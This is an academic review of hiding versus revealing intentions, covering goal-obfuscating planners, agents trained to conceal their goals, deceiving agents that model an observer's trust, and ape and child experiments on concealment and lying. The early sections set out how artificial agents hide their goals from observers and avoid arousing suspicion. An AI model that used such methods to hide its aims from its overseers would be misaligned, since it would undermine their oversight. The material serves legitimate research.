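In a related task, the observer already knows the goal and the planner has to hide or reveal the next step. Kulkarni and colleagues tested this in the same three domains, using three measures of how much two plans differ, and hiding took longer in seven of the nine comparisons. They also proved that deciding whether a suitable plan exists is EXPSPACE-complete for both of the original aims, which puts them in the same class of very hard problems.

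Two tasks can thus share an observer model completely and still differ sixfold in how long they take.

### A friend and an enemy watching together

Someone may need to use the same action to inform one person and keep another uninformed, like a footballer who feints past an opponent while signalling to a teammate. In *Signaling Friends and Head-Faking Enemies Simultaneously*, Kulkarni, Srivastava and Kambhampati (2019) extended their planner to such cases. The planner keeps one belief set for the friend and another for the enemy, and updates both by the same rule.

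In their example, two packages are at factory A and two at factory B, and a truck has to deliver two of the four. Neither observer can tell the packages apart by looking, but the friend has a database of barcodes that shows which factory a package came from. At the start there are six possible pairs. If the truck collects one package from each factory, the friend can narrow these to four, and if it collects both from factory A, to one. The enemy still has six possibilities in either case.

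They score a plan by the difference between the two observers:

(goals open to the enemy − goals open to the friend) / (number of candidate goals − 1)

The first plan scores (6 − 4)/5 = 0.4, and the second scores (6 − 1)/5 = 1, the maximum. If all the candidate goals are equally likely and a plan leaves at least *k* of them open to the enemy, a perfectly rational enemy has at most a 1/*k* chance of identifying the true goal. If the same plan leaves at most *j* open to the friend, a perfectly rational friend has at least a 1/*j* chance.

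In more complicated domains, with five candidate goals, average scores were only 0.24 to 0.36, so the friend could typically rule out 1 to 1.5 more goals than the enemy. These scores were still better than those of planners that attended only to hiding or only to clarity.

The method works only because the two observers have different sensors. If they saw the same things and started with the same beliefs, their belief sets would be identical, and no plan could inform one without informing the other. Likewise, the researcher can be open with a co-author while keeping the reviewer uninformed because the co-author has the raw data. To deal with both, she has to remember who can see what, but she doesn't need a second kind of observer model.

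### Hiding without an observer model

Strouse, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Share and Hide Intentions using Information Regularization*, went further and trained a software agent to signal or hide its goal with no observer model at all. The agent, Alice, knows which of two places is worth a reward. A second agent, Bob, has to infer this by watching Alice. But Alice trains alone, before Bob appears, and learns to maximise

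expected reward + *β* × *I*(action; goal | state)

The second term is mutual information, which measures how much, on average, seeing Alice's action reduces uncertainty about the goal when the observer also knows Alice's position. Alice gains by revealing the goal if *β* is positive and by hiding it if *β* is negative.

Suppose the goal is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and Alice steps towards it 90% of the time. Averaged over both goals, Alice steps left half the time. The information in one step is then

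0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.76 − 0.23 = 0.53 bits

out of a possible 1 bit. An observer who sees a step to the left can be 90% sure that the goal is on the left. If Alice steps left half the time whatever the goal is, both fractions become 0.5/0.5, their logarithms are zero, and the step gives nothing away. With *β* = 0.25, the more revealing habit earns a bonus of about 0.13 per step. With *β* = −0.25, it costs the same amount.

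Strouse and colleagues tried this on a five-by-five grid, with the possible goals in the two top corners. An Alice trained to signal the goal moves left or right at once. One trained to hide it goes straight up and turns only when it has to, and this route is no slower. Strouse and colleagues then trained Bobs to race against the already trained Alices. Even the best Bobs took about 30% longer to reach the goal when Alice hid it than when Alice signalled it.

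In their second game, which has two doors, Alice could pick up a key to the right door or take a longer route to a master key, which opens both doors and so doesn't reveal the goal. An Alice trained to hide its goal took the longer route from about half of its starting positions. Bob won or tied far fewer than half of its races against this Alice, compared with nearly all of its races against the other Alices.

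Neither signalling nor hiding required theory of mind here, and people can also hide things without it. A card player who takes exactly five seconds over every decision reveals nothing through timing, and needn't think about the other players at all. So neither skilful concealment nor clarity proves that someone is using an observer model. The prediction that a poor observer model will spoil both tasks applies only to people who rely on such a model.

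However, Strouse and colleagues made some decisions for Alice that a person might need theory of mind to make. They chose the sign of *β*, which depends on whether Bob will be a partner or a rival. They also chose whether to penalise information in Alice's actions or in her positions, and the right choice depends on which of these Bob can see.

Alice's method can also waste effort. If the information is zero, no observer can do better than chance. But Alice will take precautions even against a Bob that is too simple to use the information, whereas an agent that knew Bob's weaknesses could take the shorter route. Hiding would therefore take less effort with an observer model, even where it is possible without one.

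The formula also compares Alice's behavior for the present goal with something like an innocent baseline, Alice's average behavior over all goals. The penalty pushes the two together, so Alice can learn to look ordinary without working out what Bob would regard as ordinary.

### Observers who know how the planner works

The observers in both planning papers are passive. They rule out whatever doesn't fit what they have seen, but they never ask a question or look somewhere else. They also never believe anything false. As Kulkarni and colleagues point out, the true state always remains in the belief set, so if an observer is left with only one goal, it is the right one. Their planner can keep someone ignorant, as the researcher does when she merely omits the exclusions, but it can't represent a reviewer who is wrongly convinced that she recruited exactly 188 people.

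Even a passive observer can defeat a plan meant to hide a goal if it knows how the planner chooses. Suppose three goals fit what the observer has seen, and the planner always gives the same output for the same input. The observer can run a copy of the planner once for each goal and check which run produces the same observations. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) describes this attack and proposes choosing one of the candidate goals at random and running the planner as if that were the real one. The real goal then remains hidden among the candidates even from an observer who knows about the random choice.

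*Explicability?* (2018), an overview of such planning methods, defines a secure planner as one that produces the same observations whichever goal it is given. In Strouse and colleagues' terms, those observations would carry zero bits of information about the goal.

An observer's knowledge of the planner is a risk to a robot that wants to hide its goal, but it helps a robot that wants to be clear. If a friend reruns the planner, this can only narrow down the possible goals further, as the clear robot intends.

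The time-wasting moves are another weakness. Imagine that an observer thinks there is a 5% chance that the robot is hiding its goal. A robot that is hiding something would shuffle blocks around pointlessly half the time, while one with nothing to hide would do so only once in a hundred times. After seeing the shuffling, the observer should put the chance that the robot is hiding something at

(0.05 × 0.5) / (0.05 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.01) ≈ 0.72.

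These figures are invented, but they show how a plan can hide the robot's goal while revealing that the robot is hiding something. The belief set can't capture this, because it contains only the possible states, and both kinds of robot could have made those moves. To predict the observer's suspicion, the planner would have to represent what the observer believes about the planner itself.

### Suspicion and recursion

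*A Dynamic Epistemic Logic with Lying and Theory of Mind Limitations* (Top, Verbrugge and de Weerd, 2026) gives a precise account of such beliefs. It measures the order of someone's theory of mind by how many times the person can switch to another perspective. People with zero-order theory of mind can reason only about facts and visible behaviour. The reviewer needs first-order theory of mind to suspect that the researcher knows of missing participants, because he has to switch once, to her perspective. The researcher needs second-order theory of mind to foresee his suspicion, because she has to switch to his perspective and then back to her own.

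In this logic, people can attribute to others only a lower order of theory of mind than the one they are using. A researcher limited to first-order reasoning would therefore have to assume that the reviewer has no beliefs about her beliefs. She could foresee that he will assume nobody is missing from the table, which is enough to hide the exclusions from a trusting reader, but she could not foresee that he might distrust her.

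The same limits can protect a listener. In an example from Top and colleagues, one person knows a fact but tells another that she doesn't believe it. The listener has only zero-order theory of mind, so he can't make sense of a statement about her belief. He ignores it and remains as unsure of the fact as before. A liar therefore has to suit the lie to the listener. Such a listener would ignore "I know of no exclusions" but might be deceived by "nobody was excluded".

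Sarkadi, Panisson and colleagues (2019), in *Modelling Deception Using Theory of Mind in Multi-Agent Systems*, represent suspicion more simply, by a probability. Their deceiver, a software agent called Donald, answers questions from another agent, Ivan. Donald goes through the possible answers, simulates what Ivan would conclude from each, and looks for one that leads to the false belief it wants Ivan to have. It then estimates its chance of success by multiplying its estimate of Ivan's trust by its confidence in its model of Ivan's mind. If these probabilities are 0.8 and 0.7, the result is 0.56. A reckless Donald requires only 0.25, so it attempts the deception, but a cautious one requires 0.75 and doesn't.

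An honest Donald could use the same simulation to find the answer that leads Ivan to the truth. It too would need to know about Ivan's trust, because in this model Ivan responds to an answer it distrusts by believing the opposite. Donald has no model of how Ivan decides whether to accept its final conclusion. Sarkadi and colleagues say that deeper deception would have to account for this, and leave it for later work.

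The hidden-role game in *Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games* (2022) shows why a single number for trust may not be enough. A red player who is trying to hide its team can see a piece called the general. A certain move will look typical of the red team to a blue player who knows that red can see the general, but may reveal nothing to one who is unaware of the general. To choose well, the red player needs to know what blue believes about what red can see, and blue's overall level of trust doesn't determine that belief.

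When both sides can adapt, the outcome depends on who reasons more deeply. *An Arms Race in Theory-of-Mind* (2023) reports simulations of deceivers and investigators with different levels of theory of mind, in which the investigators had to be one level higher to dominate. In *AVCORP*, Saad, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe the same race, in which the deceiver reasons one order above its target and the investigator has to model how the deceiver is modelling them. They built a collection of 5,000 remarks from simulated games of Avalon, in which two of the five players secretly work against the rest. It also includes the reasoning of an investigator who considers what every other player believes but adds a further layer of beliefs only for players under strong suspicion.

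A race of this kind can also produce the behaviour that Strouse and colleagues trained directly. Alon, Schulz and colleagues (2023), in *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences*, simulated a buyer whose choices reveal its preferences to a seller. Both agents reason recursively about each other and try only to maximise their own rewards. Savvy buyers reduced the mutual information between their preferences and their actions, and suspicious sellers learned to reinterpret or disregard the buyers' signals. A buyer that models the seller and an Alice that has no model of Bob can therefore hide information in much the same way, so an experimenter couldn't tell from low mutual information which method an agent used.

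In practice the recursion usually stops early. The deceivers in the hidden-role game reason only to the second order, because earlier research found little benefit beyond that. Saad and colleagues also cite behavioural models in which people mostly reason at the first or second order. Secure planning removes the need for further recursion, since no depth of reasoning can recover information that the observations don't contain.

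### Whether honest speakers need the same recursion

Honest speakers sometimes have to switch perspective as many times as liars do. In an example from Top and colleagues, Amy knows that Ben knows that she knows about a surprise party. This takes second-order theory of mind, which Amy may need just to talk to Ben about the party without worrying that she is spoiling a secret. In another of their examples, one person truthfully says something about what the other considers possible, and the listener has to switch perspective twice to follow it. The number of switches depends on what the statement is about and is the same for true statements and lies.

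Top and colleagues also cite research linking higher orders of theory of mind to better cooperation and negotiation as well as to deception. Negotiation is a useful case because the parties' interests usually conflict only in part. De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij (2022), in *Higher-order theory of mind is especially useful in unpredictable negotiations*, argue that higher orders help most when the negotiation is hard to predict.

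A researcher with a trusting reviewer needs only one switch of perspective, whether she is honest or dishonest. If she is honest, she foresees that he will assume no participants were dropped, and she corrects him. If the reviewer is suspicious, she needs two switches in either case. *(Mal)adaptive Mentalizing in the Cognitive Hierarchy, and Its Link to Paranoia* describes simulated agents so cautious that they mistake a sincere partner for a deceiver and do worse as a result. A sincere partner who could foresee this would have a reason to reassure them.

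Honest people can avoid the recursion more often than dishonest people can. If an honest researcher gives the reviewer her raw data, he can check the result without forming any view of her motives, and she needn't anticipate what he thinks of her. A dishonest researcher can avoid the recursion only by making her behaviour uninformative. She could publish only summary tables for all her studies, whether or not she dropped any participants, and refuse every request for data. No single refusal would then reveal which studies had exclusions, but she might have trouble finding a journal that would accept her papers.

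## Experiments that keep the task and change the partner

Kulkarni and colleagues designed their planner to use one observer model both to reveal and to conceal. To find out whether apes and people do the same, psychologists can keep the apparatus and the partner's view of it fixed and change only what the partner stands to gain. Similarly, a researcher could write up the same study first for a co-author who will share the credit and then for a rival who will exploit any weakness. If both see only the summary table, she needs the same knowledge of what her reader can't see in each case. If she handles the co-author well and the rival badly, the trouble must lie in how she uses that knowledge, or in whether she wants to use it.

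Most comparisons change the task along with the partner. A chimpanzee that sneaks food past a rival but ignores a helpful hint from a human has faced two different tasks, and one may have been easier.

### Showing a choice or hiding it

In *Children, chimpanzees, and bonobos adjust the visibility of their actions*, Grueneisen, Duguid and colleagues (2017) used a transparent box with four towers side by side, each holding two pieces of food. An ape chose a tower by pulling a rope, which dropped the food to a lower platform. A second ape, in the next room, then chose a tower by pulling a lower rope. A barrier hid two of the towers from the second ape, but the first ape could see all four.

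In the cooperative game, each ape got one piece if they chose the same tower and nothing if they didn't, so the first ape did best by choosing a tower its partner could see. In the competitive game, the partner got both pieces if they chose the same tower, and the first ape got both if they chose different ones, so the first ape did best by choosing a tower behind the barrier. In both games, the partner had to match the first ape's choice. It succeeded 98% of the time when it could see the choice and 44.6% of the time when it had to guess between the two hidden towers.

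From these figures we can work out how many pieces the first ape could expect from each choice:

| | Visible tower | Hidden tower |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative game | 0.98 × 1 = 0.98 | 0.446 × 1 ≈ 0.45 |
| Competitive game | 0.02 × 2 = 0.04 | 0.554 × 2 ≈ 1.11 |

Choosing well earned an ape about half a piece more food per trial in the cooperative game and a whole piece more in the competitive one. But an ape that chose well against a competitor still got no food almost half the time, which may have been discouraging.

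Eight chimpanzees and four bonobos took part. Another five chimpanzees and three bonobos did not complete the training, in which the apes had to show that they understood the apparatus and spent time on the partner's side with a barrier in the way. For 24 trials, half of the apes played the cooperative game and half played the competitive game, and then they swapped. In the first round, the cooperating apes chose correctly 70.8% of the time and the competing apes 52.1%, which is about chance level. The chimpanzees did better than the bonobos in that round, but the difference disappeared when both rounds were included.

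The children were 48 four-year-olds, with an average age of about four and a half. They played for marbles against a puppet that an experimenter operated, 24 of them in each game, for six trials. Their results were the reverse of the apes':

| | Correct when cooperating (visible tower) | Correct when competing (hidden tower) | Visible choices with a passive partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apes, both rounds | 67.7% | 44.1% | 51.9% |
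| Children | 52.8% | 70.8% | 52.2% |

The last column comes from a separate test in which the partner sat passively and couldn't affect the reward. Neither apes nor children had a preference between visible and hidden options in that test, so a simple liking for one or the other does not explain the results.

Both apes and children responded to the partner's interests. Apes chose visible towers 68% of the time when cooperating and 56% when competing, and children did so 53% and 29% of the time. But apes did better than chance only when cooperating, where showing their choice helped them, and children only when competing, where hiding it helped.

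The apes did better than the children at showing but worse at hiding. A single ability can't produce this cross-over if it affects scores in the same way in both groups, but it probably didn't. The apes learned the game through long training and played it with another ape, while the children learned it within a day, partly from spoken instructions, and played with a puppet. There is some evidence that willingness also differed. After the game, the experimenter asked the children whether it had been easier to win with the visible or the hidden towers. Those who had cooperated answered more accurately than those who had competed, although they had made worse choices in the game. Grueneisen and colleagues suggest that the children may have found hiding more fun, even when it earned them fewer marbles.

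A few of the cooperating children chose a tower behind the barrier and then pointed to it where their partner couldn't see them pointing. They were apparently trying to inform their partner but had lost track of what the partner could see, much as a researcher might forget that nobody else knows about her exclusions. Grueneisen and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which two-year-olds often assumed that an adult knew about an object she couldn't see, but only while she stayed engaged with them. If friendly contact makes children assume that knowledge is shared, they may find it harder to keep track of what a friend doesn't know than what a rival doesn't know.

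The apes did badly when competing, and they couldn't be asked why. Grueneisen and colleagues can't rule out that the apes understood the cooperative set-up better, and they warn against concluding that apes are generally better at reading minds when they cooperate. The right move also changed from showing to hiding when the partner became a competitor, so the two games differ in operation as well as stance. In the earlier notation, the experiment measured *a + b + c*, which was negative for the apes and positive for the children. The apes may have been bad at dealing with a rival, at hiding, or only at doing both at once.

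### Misleading a partner who also wins

The sticker game of Tsoi and colleagues avoids this ambiguity because the child has to point to the empty cup whether or not the experimenter shares the prize. Its result, *a + c*, excludes *b*, the demands of concealment that everyone faces.

Only the younger four-year-olds did better when cooperating. This dependence on age was statistically significant (p = 0.015), but Tsoi and colleagues had not predicted it and added it to the analysis after registering their plan. It was also small, as their full model, which included game version, age and gender, explained only about 6% of the variation in how many stickers the children won.

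The first trial showed no sign of the difference (p = 0.495). This matters because it was the only trial on which children had to predict the experimenter's reaction without any experience of the game. She always believed them, though nobody had told them she would, so on later trials they could follow the rule "she picks whichever cup I point to" without thinking about her beliefs. Tsoi and colleagues reply that this rule would work equally well in both versions, so it doesn't explain why the younger children did better in one of them. Children also improved at similar rates in the two versions, with 61% of them winning on the first trial and 77% on the fourth. And with so little data from one trial per child, a small difference could have been there from the start without showing up.

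Tsoi and colleagues also checked whether competition had made the younger children less able to control themselves. Each child took a test of inhibitory control, saying "day" to pictures of night and "night" to pictures of day. In the competitive version, a good score won stickers for the child alone, and in the other it won stickers for both the child and the experimenter. The younger children did not do noticeably worse in the competitive version (p = 0.49 for the dependence on age), and a memory question showed no difference either. So a general loss of self-control probably doesn't explain the result, though suppressing the wrong word for a picture is not quite the same as withholding the truth from someone who has just asked for it.

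Adults showed a larger difference. In an online version with 194 people, those who cooperated won 71% of the time and those who competed won 51%, a gap of 0.72 standard deviations. In a second study, 174 people played both versions and won 81% of the time when cooperating and 66% when competing, a gap of 0.54 standard deviations. Most of them preferred the cooperative game, and they felt better about pointing to the empty cup when cooperating. The difference remained after accounting for these preferences and for how quickly people responded.

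These adults weren't necessarily bad at misleading a rival. Suppose a player points to the empty cup 80% of the time. An opponent who notices this can choose the other cup and find the sticker 80% of the time. A player who points at random wins half the time whatever the opponent does, so random pointing is the safest policy against a clever opponent. But the opponent here was a script that always chose the cup the player indicated, so random pointing needlessly lost half the stickers. The competing adults in the first study behaved almost like random players. They won 51% of the time and switched between pointing to the right and the wrong cup an average of 1.31 times in four trials, compared with 1.5 for a random player and 0.85 for the cooperating adults.

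Tsoi and colleagues accept that adults may have reasoned more deeply about a competitor than about a partner, and lost stickers as a result. If so, the lower score reflects more mindreading. They think this explanation fits the four-year-olds less well, because such recursive reasoning appears at around seven, and the children switched about equally often in both versions. The game also leaves out what makes concealment hard for the researcher, because a partner who believes everything never becomes suspicious or checks an answer against an earlier one.

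The results for four-year-olds seem to conflict. They did better when competing in the tower game but not in the sticker game, though their average age was nearly the same in both. The results could be reconciled if *a* and *c* had the same values in both games, but the games differ in so many ways that they may well not. In the tower game *a + b + c* was positive, and in the sticker game *a + c* was negative or zero, so under this assumption *b*, the effect of concealing itself, would have to be positive. Four-year-olds would then do better when they have to hide something, which fits the suggestion that they enjoyed hiding.

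The cooperating children also may not have been deceiving anyone. Both players gained if the experimenter guessed wrong, so a child could have pointed to the empty cup as a helpful suggestion, meaning "choose this one" rather than "the stickers are here". In the first adult study, only 11% of the people who cooperated used words such as "deception" to describe their strategy, compared with 27% of those who competed. Tsoi and colleagues suggest that people may be reluctant to admit deceiving a partner. But if people thought of pointing as a suggestion when they cooperated, they were not really doing the same thing in both versions, and part of the advantage came from how easy it is to tell a willing partner what to do.

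### Do apes read minds mainly to compete?

Before the tower experiment, most of the evidence suggested that chimpanzees use their understanding of others mainly against rivals. Much of it came from Brian Hare, Josep Call and Michael Tomasello, whose 2001 paper mentions the primatologist Frans de Waal's observation that chimpanzees sometimes cover a fearful grimace with their hands, presumably to keep others from seeing it. Melis, Call and Tomasello (2006), in *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) conceal visual and auditory information from others*, tested such behaviour under controlled conditions by having chimpanzees compete for food with a human in a booth, who could pull it out of their reach. The chimpanzees could reach for it through a clear or an opaque tunnel and, according to the review *Gaze following*, preferred the opaque one. Orangutans showed no preference in a later version.

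*Social cognition and metacognition in great apes* describes another experiment, which tested whether chimpanzees remember what a competitor has seen. An experimenter put food in two of three buckets. The chimpanzee saw both being filled, but its competitor saw only one. When the competitor had already chosen a bucket out of the chimpanzee's sight, the chimpanzee avoided the one they had both seen filled, since its food was probably gone. The experiment was designed to rule out the simpler explanation that chimpanzees avoid any food a competitor has ever looked at.

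In four experiments, Hare and Tomasello (2004), in *Chimpanzees are more skilful in competitive than in cooperative cognitive tasks*, gave chimpanzees the same kinds of task with either a cooperative or a competitive partner. The chimpanzees did better with the competitor. In one task, they failed to find food when a helpful human pointed to its container, but they knew where the food was when a competing human reached for the container without getting to it. In both cases, they saw an arm stretched out towards the container.

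If chimpanzees understood others only as rivals, anticipating detection might be the older ability and anticipating objections a human addition. That would reverse the hypothesis that concealment needs extra components. Researchers have disagreed mainly about why the apes failed the cooperative tests.

In *Apes’ and children’s understanding of cooperative and competitive motives*, Herrmann and Tomasello (2006) had a human communicate in both the cooperative and competitive conditions, because Hare and Tomasello's competitor had not been trying to communicate. They tested ten chimpanzees and two bonobos. One experimenter pointed to the correct container and said "Look here", while another, who had earlier snatched food away, held out her palm towards it and said "No, don't take this one". The apes chose correctly 56% of the time after the helpful gesture, which was not reliably above chance,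 and 69% of the time after the prohibition. Children showed the same pattern at 18 months and the opposite pattern at 24 months. Herrmann and Tomasello conclude that an ape can work out that nobody would forbid an empty container, but finds it hard to understand that someone is trying to help by informing it.

Grueneisen and colleagues offer a different reading of such failures. To use a helpful hint, an ape has to assume that the human has a generous motive, which chimpanzees rarely show one another. In the tower game, it only had to assume that its partner also wanted food, and it could use the partner to get its own. Apes may therefore have struggled in earlier tests because the help was unselfish, rather than because they had trouble cooperating. *Japanese Macaques’ (Macaca fuscata) sensitivity to human gaze and visual perspective* reviews another objection, that tests in which a human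 shares food are unnatural because primates usually compete for it with their own kind.

The newest reply is that the apes weren't paying attention. In *Chimpanzees follow human pointing when attention is engaged*, Melis, Rossano and colleagues (2026) hid tools in one of two boxes, and nine chimpanzees needed the tools to get grapes. When the experimenter pointed to the right box, called the chimpanzee's name and imitated chimpanzee food grunts, the chimpanzees chose correctly 73% of the time. They scored 53% with pointing and gaze alone, and 46% with gaze and grunts but no pointing. Melis, Rossano and colleagues suggest that chimpanzees searching for food ignore others unless those others might compete with them, in which case competition would help them notice a signal rather than understand it.

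That account fits the earlier results, but their experiment had no competitive condition, so it didn't test whether attention explains the advantage Hare and Tomasello found. The human in Herrmann and Tomasello's experiment had also called the ape's name before pointing, without success. Melis, Rossano and colleagues suspect apes need several attention-grabbing cues together.

In all these pointing experiments, the ape receives information. A researcher who anticipates objections or detection decides what someone else will receive, so experiments in which the ape controls what its partner sees more closely resemble her situation.

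In one of these experiments, chimpanzees met a human who was either a helper, who gave them any food she could see, or a competitor, who took it away. *Chimpanzees strategically manipulate what others can see* (Karg, Schmelz and colleagues, 2015) reports that the chimpanzees left more food covered when they knew the competitor was coming. They also uncovered food for the helper, though seldom before she arrived. But they didn't cover food that was already in view to save it from the competitor, so they withheld food only by leaving it covered, as the researcher does with a plain omission.

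In *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) strategically manipulate their environment*, Kaufhold, Sánchez-Amaro and colleagues (2024) report that Karg and colleagues blamed the self-control that the task required. Kaufhold's team tested that idea with a different kind of action. Ten chimpanzees could release food onto a seesaw, and it slid either to a place that only they could reach or to one that a dominant chimpanzee could also reach. They could first tip the seesaw the other way. Pulling the same rope could share the food or deny it, depending on where the dominant chimpanzee was.

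They tipped the seesaw away from the shared side in 25.9% of the trials in which it started there, and towards the shared side in only 9.6% of the others. When the reward was a single piece of banana, they got it in about a quarter of the trials in which they left it heading for the shared side, and in 97% of those in which they redirected it. Yet they often didn't redirect the food, especially when they had to walk past the rope that released it to reach the one that tipped the seesaw. Based on the published percentages, they redirected food from the shared side in roughly 38% of trials when they started near the tipping rope and 14% when they started on the far side. The longer walk may also have discouraged them.

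Kaufhold and colleagues still hold that chimpanzees generally do better in competitive experiments. Their own experiment shows that chimpanzees will take active steps to keep food from a rival, and that self-control may limit how often they do. But it offers little support for the idea that chimpanzees understand rivals better than partners, because they had to predict what the dominant chimpanzee could reach, not what it could see or what it believed, and no version of the task let both animals gain by cooperating.

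Evidence that apes track a helper's ignorance is recent and disputed. In *Bonobos point more for ignorant than knowledgeable social partners*, Townrow and Krupenye (2025) tested only three bonobos, with a human who would give them a hidden treat if he knew where it was. Smithsonian Magazine's *When Bonobos Know What You Don’t, They’ll Tell You* reports that the bonobos generally waited if Townrow had seen where the treat went, and quickly pointed to the right cup if he hadn't. Catherine Crockford, who was not involved in the study, told Michigan Public (2025) that at least two of the three showed the effect.

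The bonobos may simply have learned when they need to point to get food. Tauzin (2025), in *Communicative mentalization is limited in nonhuman great apes*, notes that during training the human always saw the food being hidden and handed it over whether or not the bonobos pointed. They could have learned not to point in that situation without thinking about what he knew. When he hadn't seen the food being hidden, they got it only a third of the time if they didn't point. In experiments by Tauzin and colleagues that gave no chance to practise, both apes and human infants could adjust how they pointed, but only the infants did so to give an ignorant partner more useful information. The objection about learning is weaker for the tower game, where the apes did not improve from trial to trial, although they too had been trained for a long time.

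*Tolerant and despotic macaques show divergent temperament but similar theory of mind* (2025) compares rhesus macaques, which have strict hierarchies, with the more tolerant Barbary macaques on following another's gaze and judging what others know and are trying to do. The two species differed in temperament but had similar theory of mind. If rivalry made primates good at reading minds, the rhesus macaques should have been better at it, because their social lives are harsher.

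The tower experiment is a counterexample to the claim that apes can use what others see only when competing. But it tested only 12 apes, and nobody can fully explain its competitive result, so it does not establish that apes are better partners than rivals. The other experiments do not show that concealment was the first use of mindreading, because the cooperative tests that apes failed mostly required them to trust that a human was being helpful, which is a different problem from working out what a partner can see.

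### Being seen and being judged

Someone who knows that others are watching may not care what they think. Engelmann, Herrmann and Tomasello (2012) tested whether being watched changes behaviour in *Five-Year Olds, but Not Chimpanzees, Attempt to Manage Their Reputations*. They gave 96 five-year-olds a sheet to fill with stickers. Some children were one sticker short and could take it from a sheet meant for another child. They took it in 24% of trials when alone and in 4% when an unfamiliar child was watching. Others had a spare sticker that they could give to the next child. They gave it away in 11% of trials when alone and in 28% when watched, though this difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.07).

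In a similar experiment, fourteen chimpanzees could pull a rope to move food out of a lower-ranking female's reach or, in the other task, into it. Being watched by a high-ranking male made no detectable difference to how often they did either. They took food away from her in 20% of trials with him watching and 23% without him, and helped her in 34% with him watching and 36% without him.

The chimpanzees probably noticed the male and realised that he could see them, given how they behave when they compete for food. But to worry about their reputation, they would also have to think about what he thought of them, which takes second-order theory of mind, and care about it. Engelmann and colleagues suspect that chimpanzees lack both the ability and the motivation, but the experiment can't separate the two. Motive is a particular problem because the chimpanzees couldn't eat the food they took away.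 The researchers designed it this way because they expected almost every chimpanzee to steal otherwise, but it also meant that a thief had nothing to gain.

The children cared about being watched even though the observer was another child, who had no authority to punish them. They responded by behaving better, like Sperber's speakers, who are honest because their hearers are vigilant. They didn't need to work out what the other child couldn't see, since they avoided a bad reputation by not misbehaving.

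The same distinction applies to the researcher. Even if she knows the reviewer will open the raw data and find the 12 missing people, she may submit the paper unchanged because she doesn't mind what he will think of her. Anyone judging her ability from that paper alone would wrongly conclude that she hadn't foreseen that he would find them.

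## Studies of which children lie, help and understand minds

In the tower and sticker games, researchers compared how well groups did with a partner and with a rival. Psychologists can also study which individuals do well. If anticipating objections and anticipating detection are two uses of one capacity, children who are good at working out what others believe should be better than their peers at both explaining and lying, and teaching children to reason about beliefs should improve both skills.

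Researchers have to adjust for age, which alone can produce this pattern because five-year-olds do nearly everything better than three-year-olds. Differences in willingness can hide the pattern. A child who never lies in a game may be unable to lie or may think lying is wrong. Most studies count how often children lie, which mixes ability with willingness.

### Children who start to lie

In *A Longitudinal Study of the Relations Between Theory of Mind, Executive Function, and Lying* (Zhao, Shang and colleagues, 2021), 97 Chinese children played a hiding game three times, about four months apart. They averaged nearly four years old at the start. As in the competitive sticker game, the experimenter closed her eyes while the child hid a sticker, and the child could keep it only by pointing her to the empty cup. The children lied in 4.6 of ten rounds at the first test, 6.2 at the second and 8.4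 at the third.

Each time, the children also took tests of theory of mind, inhibitory control and working memory. Zhao and colleagues then examined whether a skill at one test predicted lying at the next, allowing for the child's age and vocabulary at the start. In simplified form, their model was

later lying = *a* × earlier lying + *b* × earlier skill + everything else

and *b* shows whether the skill adds anything to what earlier lying already predicts. Psychologists call such a model cross-lagged because it also runs the other way, from earlier lying to later skill.

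Children's understanding that other people can want different things predicted more lying four months later (*b* = 0.23, p = 0.012). Knowledge access and inhibitory control at the second test also predicted lying at the third, but both narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.056 and 0.063). Understanding false belief did not predict lying.

Children may only need to understand knowledge access to deceive in this game. A child who realises that the experimenter had her eyes closed and wants the sticker for herself has a reason to point to the wrong cup. This fits the theory that people understand knowledge before belief.

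The evidence is thin, though. At the first test, 91% of the children already understood that people can have different desires, so the significant result depends on comparing about nine children with all the others. Zhao and colleagues tested whether each of seven skills predicted later lying over two intervals. Of those 14 tests, 0.7 would be significant by chance alone on average. The study was also unlikely to detect a link between understanding false belief and later lying, because only 10% of the children passed the false-belief test the first time and 30% the second.

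A study of slightly older children found a different result. In *Earlier false belief understanding predicts later lie-telling behavior in preschool children*, Wang, Gao and Shao (2024) used the same kind of game and the same intervals to test 104 children, whose average age was four and a half at the start. Earlier understanding of false belief predicted later lying both times (*b* = 0.24 and 0.26), but earlier lying did not predict later understanding. Understanding false belief may start to matter for lying once enough children can do it. However, Wang and colleagues describe a 2019 study by Victoria Talwar and others that tested children at four and again at six, and found no link between lying and either theory of mind or executive function.

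Wang and colleagues measured inhibitory control at the start with a game of Simon Says. Scores on the game had correlations of −0.06, −0.01 and −0.11 with lying at the three tests, so children with more self-control did not lie more. Pointing to an empty cup may not take much self-control by age four and a half.

Cross-lagged models can show which change came first, but not whether it caused the other. A child who talks a lot with her parents might learn early that people don't know what they haven't seen and, a few months later, that it is fun to fool them. Those conversations would then explain both. Adjusting for earlier lying doesn't remove all the existing differences between children either, because one score is a poor measure of a child's tendency to lie. In the study by Wang and colleagues, lying scores correlated at only 0.53 and 0.35 from one test to the next. Any part of the tendency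 that the earlier score misses can look like an effect of the skill.

### Teaching honest children about minds

An experiment avoids these problems because researchers randomly choose which children receive the training. Ding, Wellman and colleagues (2015), in *Theory-of-Mind Training Causes Honest Young Children to Lie*, trained three-year-olds who did not yet lie. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Understanding Others’ Thoughts Enables Young Kids to Lie*, they found 42 children who told the truth in all ten rounds of a hiding game, and so lost every candy. They randomly assigned these children to training in theory of mind or to lessons on physical concepts, with six sessions on alternate days. In one theory-of-mind exercise, children said what they thought was in a pencil box, discovered that it did not contain pencils, and worked out what somebody else would expect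 to find in it.

The children who learned about minds improved on theory-of-mind tests and lied more than the others, and the difference in lying lasted for over a month. The exercises did not teach them to hold back the truth or keep a story straight. If the training worked as intended, these three-year-olds already had everything they needed to mislead someone about a candy except an understanding of other minds.

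The training may also have taught children that fooling people is allowed, because they saw an adult play tricks such as showing them a pencil box with something else inside. As the Association for Psychological Science notes, the results don't show which parts of the training mattered. Children in both groups also lied more and more as they played the hiding game after the training, though the trained group still lied more.

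In a 2018 experiment by Ding and others, children who spent four days learning to deceive did better on false-belief tests the next day. Wang and colleagues suspect that the improvement was brief and came from practice in taking another person's perspective.

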